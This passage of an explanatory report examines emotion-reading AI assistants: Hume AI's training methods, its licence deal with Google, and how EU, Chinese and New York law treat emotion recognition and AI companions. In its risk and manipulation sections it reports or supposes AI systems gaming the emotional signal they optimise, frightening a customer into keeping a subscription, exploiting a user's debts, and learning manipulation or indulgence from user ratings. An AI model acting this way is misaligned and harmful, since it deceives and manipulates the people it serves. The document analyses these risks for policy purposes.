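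Cowen's later launch post, *Introducing EVI 3* (May 2025), describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to identify and refine the preferred qualities of any voice, and doesn't mention training on users' emotional reactions. The investment research firm Contrary Research calls Hume's method "reinforcement learning from human expression", but also explains it as refining output towards preferred vocal qualities. The current EVI documentation keeps most of the 2024 feature list but not the line about happiness and satisfaction. These differences don't show whether Hume stopped training on users' reactions, or how much it ever did. Neither launch post specifies the reward or reports whether users were better off afterwards.

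The evaluations in the EVI 3 post can't settle this either. Participants talked to EVI 3 and GPT-4o for one to three minutes, having been told to get the AI to say something interesting. On average, they rated EVI 3 higher on all seven qualities, including empathy and amusement. In another test, they acted out emotions and judged whether the model recognised them. These are reasonable tests of a voice product, but a few pleasant minutes of conversation provide little evidence about well-being.

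Hume makes a more promising suggestion in its older FAQ. The developer of an AI tutor could find out which expressions predict students' performance and well-being, then use those expressions to fine-tune the tutor. Performance is a check that doesn't depend on the student's face. If students who frown learn more, the tutor should sometimes do things that make students frown. But the developer would need to keep measuring performance, because training could change which expressions predict it.

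### Google's licence and hires

Hume's methods may now spread well beyond EVI. In January 2026, Hume AI (2026) announced that it had agreed to give Google a non-exclusive licence to some of its technologies, that Cowen had joined Google, and that Andrew Ettinger was Hume's new chief executive. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, citing *Wired*, reported that the deal was with Google DeepMind and that several of Hume's top engineers would also move there. Hume remains a separate company, and other AI laboratories can use its "voice gym", a reinforcement learning system for making voice models more realistic and expressive.

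eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) compares the deal with Google's $2.4 billion arrangement with the coding company Windsurf and Microsoft's $650 million one with Inflection, in which a large company also gained a smaller one's leaders without buying it outright. It also reports that Hume's website listed LG among its customers.

Google has a platform that lets assistants control people's homes, a licence for some of Hume's technology, and the scientist who argued for training AI on signs of happiness. Hume's statement doesn't specify which technologies the licence covers or where Google will use them, so there is no evidence yet that Google's home products will read emotions or learn from them.

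### Which features carry the risk

For both thermostats and chatbots, the most important feature is whether the system is designed to improve the signal it uses to infer how a person feels. The harm this does depends on whether the system can improve the feeling more easily than it can give the person what they want. There is hardly an easier way when someone is cold, because the simplest remedy is to heat the room. But using an amber lamp or a soothing sentence to ease guilt, fear or anger is often easier than meeting the want behind the feeling. The risk is greater when the person can't tell that the system took the easier way, or when its owner profits from it. Even physical comfort is at risk if the system can gradually change what the person finds comfortable, as in the case of the drifting thermostat.

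A developer could set different rules for different functions of the same device. A kitchen speaker can reasonably repeat the time of a traveller's train if she sounds confused. But if she asks whether to claim compensation for a delay, the developer shouldn't use the relief in her voice to train the speaker's advice, particularly if the railway company supplies the device.

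## What the law says about assistants that read emotion

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 and applying in stages, restricts emotion inference most tightly at work and in education. An employer normally can't legally put a sadness-detecting speaker in an office, though a family can use the same speaker at home. By contrast, since July 2026 China has required companies that offer AI companions to detect emotional distress. New York has a similar but narrower requirement.

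### Biometric data and typed words

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EU data protection law requires the data to identify the person uniquely, but the AI Act doesn't, so a pulse reading can count.

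The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain what counts as emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act. The definition covers inferring emotion from how someone types, but not from what they write. It covers concluding that someone is happy, but not just observing that they are smiling. Detecting pain or fatigue doesn't count, because these are physical states. A thermostat that works out whether someone is cold is therefore probably outside the definition. A sales assistant that listens for tiredness and then makes its offer is probably outside it too, which is more worrying. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

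There are good reasons to single out biometric data. People have less control over their pulse than over their words, and a definition that included text might cover almost every chatbot. The Act's preamble also raises doubts about the science, much like those of Barrett and colleagues. The main weakness of this approach is that typed words can reveal feelings too. In earlier experiments, models needed no sensor to become more indulgent towards distressed users.

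### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data. The guidelines limit the ban to systems that use such data, to match the definition, but a court could in principle extend it to text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also notes the difference in wording.

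The ban prohibits a call centre from tracking its employees' anger, but doesn't cover its customers'. Job applicants have the same protection as employees. A language-coaching app that detects strain in a learner's voice is legal if she downloaded it herself, but not if her university requires her to use it.

The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer can't monitor general stress levels or look for burnout, even to help staff. It may measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery if the stress poses a specific danger, but it can't use the results to judge that person's performance.

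The ban makes sense because employees and students often can't refuse without risking their jobs or grades. But it also blocks some help they might want. People may find it just as hard to refuse in other settings. A critique in EUobserver points out that the ban leaves out border management, healthcare and public services.

### Telling people, and the postponed duties

Outside work and education, the main duty in force is to inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires the deployer (the organisation or professional using the system) to inform them clearly and no later than their first exposure, with an exception for some criminal investigations. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations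 under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The notice has to disclose that the system is operating, but need not explain what it is for. A company that copied the headset experiment's hidden sensing would break this rule. The announcement halfway through that experiment might have satisfied it, although participants still didn't know how the chatbot used their signals. EU data protection law partly fills this gap by requiring organisations to tell people why they are processing personal data.

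The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation, testing and monitoring. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines for the high-risk category in June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

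### Four assistants under the Act

| Assistant | Emotion recognition system? | Who must tell people about it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that infers sadness from typed words | No | Nobody | Legal |
| Company phone assistant that infers it from callers' tone | Yes | The company | Legal with notice |
| Home speaker that infers it from a family's voices | Yes | Not the family; the supplier's position is unclear | Legal |
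| The same speaker, used by an employer on office staff | Yes | Notice doesn't make it legal | Banned, apart from medical or safety uses |

The "legal" entries assume that the assistant complies with other laws and doesn't manipulate anyone. The chatbot's maker must still ensure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but doesn't have to tell them that the chatbot is estimating their mood. If the chatbot also analysed users' typing rhythm for signs of sadness, it would count as an emotion recognition system.

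The phone assistant is the clearest case, because the European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices as high-risk. Hume AI's warning that its labels describe how a voice sounds, not what the speaker feels, probably wouldn't change this. Under the guidelines on the workplace ban, a company can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, and a label such as "very anxious" goes well beyond noting a raised voice. A general voice model that only answers a trembling voice more gently is harder to classify, because the definition depends on the system's purpose. Under the Act, that purpose is determined partly from the provider's instructions and advertising.

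The duty to inform largely doesn't apply at home, because someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer. Parents with a smart speaker that detects sadness, for example, don't have to tell the babysitter about it. The supplier might count as a deployer if it runs the service under its own authority, but the definition is unclear on this. A host who regularly rents out a flat with such a speaker would probably have to tell guests, since regular economic benefit makes the use professional. Even in a private home, the speaker would still be high-risk, since the Commission classifies a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results.

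In one example from the guidelines, an employer may not use digital assistants to measure employees' anxiety or boredom, unless stress or lack of concentration would create a specific danger. The guidelines define a workplace broadly, so an employer probably couldn't avoid the ban by sending a smart speaker to an employee who works from home.

### Harmful manipulation

Two further bans apply to any AI system, whatever signals it uses and wherever it operates. The first covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The second covers exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system aims to distort behaviour or has that effect, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

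These conditions exclude much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The home-security assistant that frightened a customer into keeping her subscription probably cost her too little for the harm to be significant. Loneliness and tiredness aren't on the list of vulnerabilities, so exploiting them would be prohibited only if it fell under the first ban.

The nurse who told her employer's chatbot about her burnout and money troubles has a better case. The workplace ban doesn't apply on the Commission's interpretation, because she typed this information. But if the chatbot used her debts to push her into shifts that endangered her health, it might be illegally exploiting her economic situation.

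These bans address the harm itself, so a company can't escape them by switching from a microphone to text. Their weakness is that someone has to show both that behaviour was distorted and the harm. The bans can cover distortion that nobody intended, but if a chatbot learned manipulation from users' ratings, a court would have to decide whether a technique that emerged from training is "purposefully" manipulative.

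### China's rules on humanlike services

China published draft rules in late December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as a response to addiction and other psychological harms from AI companions and chatbots, and as a move beyond the country's earlier focus on controlling online content. It was unclear whether the draft covered only companions or almost every chatbot.

Five Chinese government bodies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. They cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and sustain emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that customer service, work assistance, education and scientific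 research are exempt. These exemptions settle much of the question of which assistants the rules cover, although many people also confide in assistants sold for work.

Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use. They therefore have to assess users' emotions at least well enough to recognise distress. Going by Xinhua's summary, the duty is less demanding for dependence, because a provider could limit excessive use by counting hours. But hours are a poor measure of dependence, since someone may talk to a companion all evening to learn Spanish, and someone who uses one for ten minutes a day may have stopped seeing his friends.

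The rules also prohibit providers from using sensitive personal data from companion conversations to train AI models, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. If records of users' emotions count as sensitive, this could discourage companies from training companions to make users feel good. Companies could still train with simulated users, as RLVER did.

The case for China's approach is that a companion can do harm by failing to notice distress, and Aquilina and colleagues' simulations suggest that detection can help. The main weakness is that providers must monitor intimate conversations to detect distress. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists national security among the official aims, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content, oversees compliance. The rules promise users control over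 their data, but this may offer limited protection against the state.

### New York's companion law

New York's law requires much less monitoring. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it illegal to offer an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the companion detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California introduced similar requirements in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*.

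The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) explicitly includes text among the signals that "emotional recognition algorithms" interpret, unlike the EU's definition. But an AI companion only has to detect what users express about suicide or self-harm, not sadness in their voices.

The limited response suits an unreliable detector. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 conversations involve a real danger of suicide, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 conversations, of which only nine, or 8%, involve real danger. Showing a hotline number to 100 people who don't need it does little harm, but suspending their accounts or calling their relatives would do much more harm.

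The law's main weakness is its definition of a companion. To qualify, a system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions without prompting, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that never asks such questions seems to fall outside the law, even if it meets the other two conditions and a user repeatedly tells it that she wants to die. The law also exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help.

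### Complying with all three

A company could offer the same AI companion in China, the EU and New York. The companion could look for distress in users' messages, which China requires and the AI Act's emotion recognition rules don't restrict, and respond to suicidal messages as New York requires. If it also analysed users' voices for emotion, the company would need, to be safe, to tell its European users about the analysis and prepare for the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

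The approaches differ most on education. China exempts educational services from its companion rules, whereas the EU applies its strictest limits to education. According to the Commission's guidelines, a European school may not use a system that analyses students' voices for signs of depression, even to help them. But if a student types that she is depressed, the school's chatbot may recognise this and tell her where to find a counsellor.
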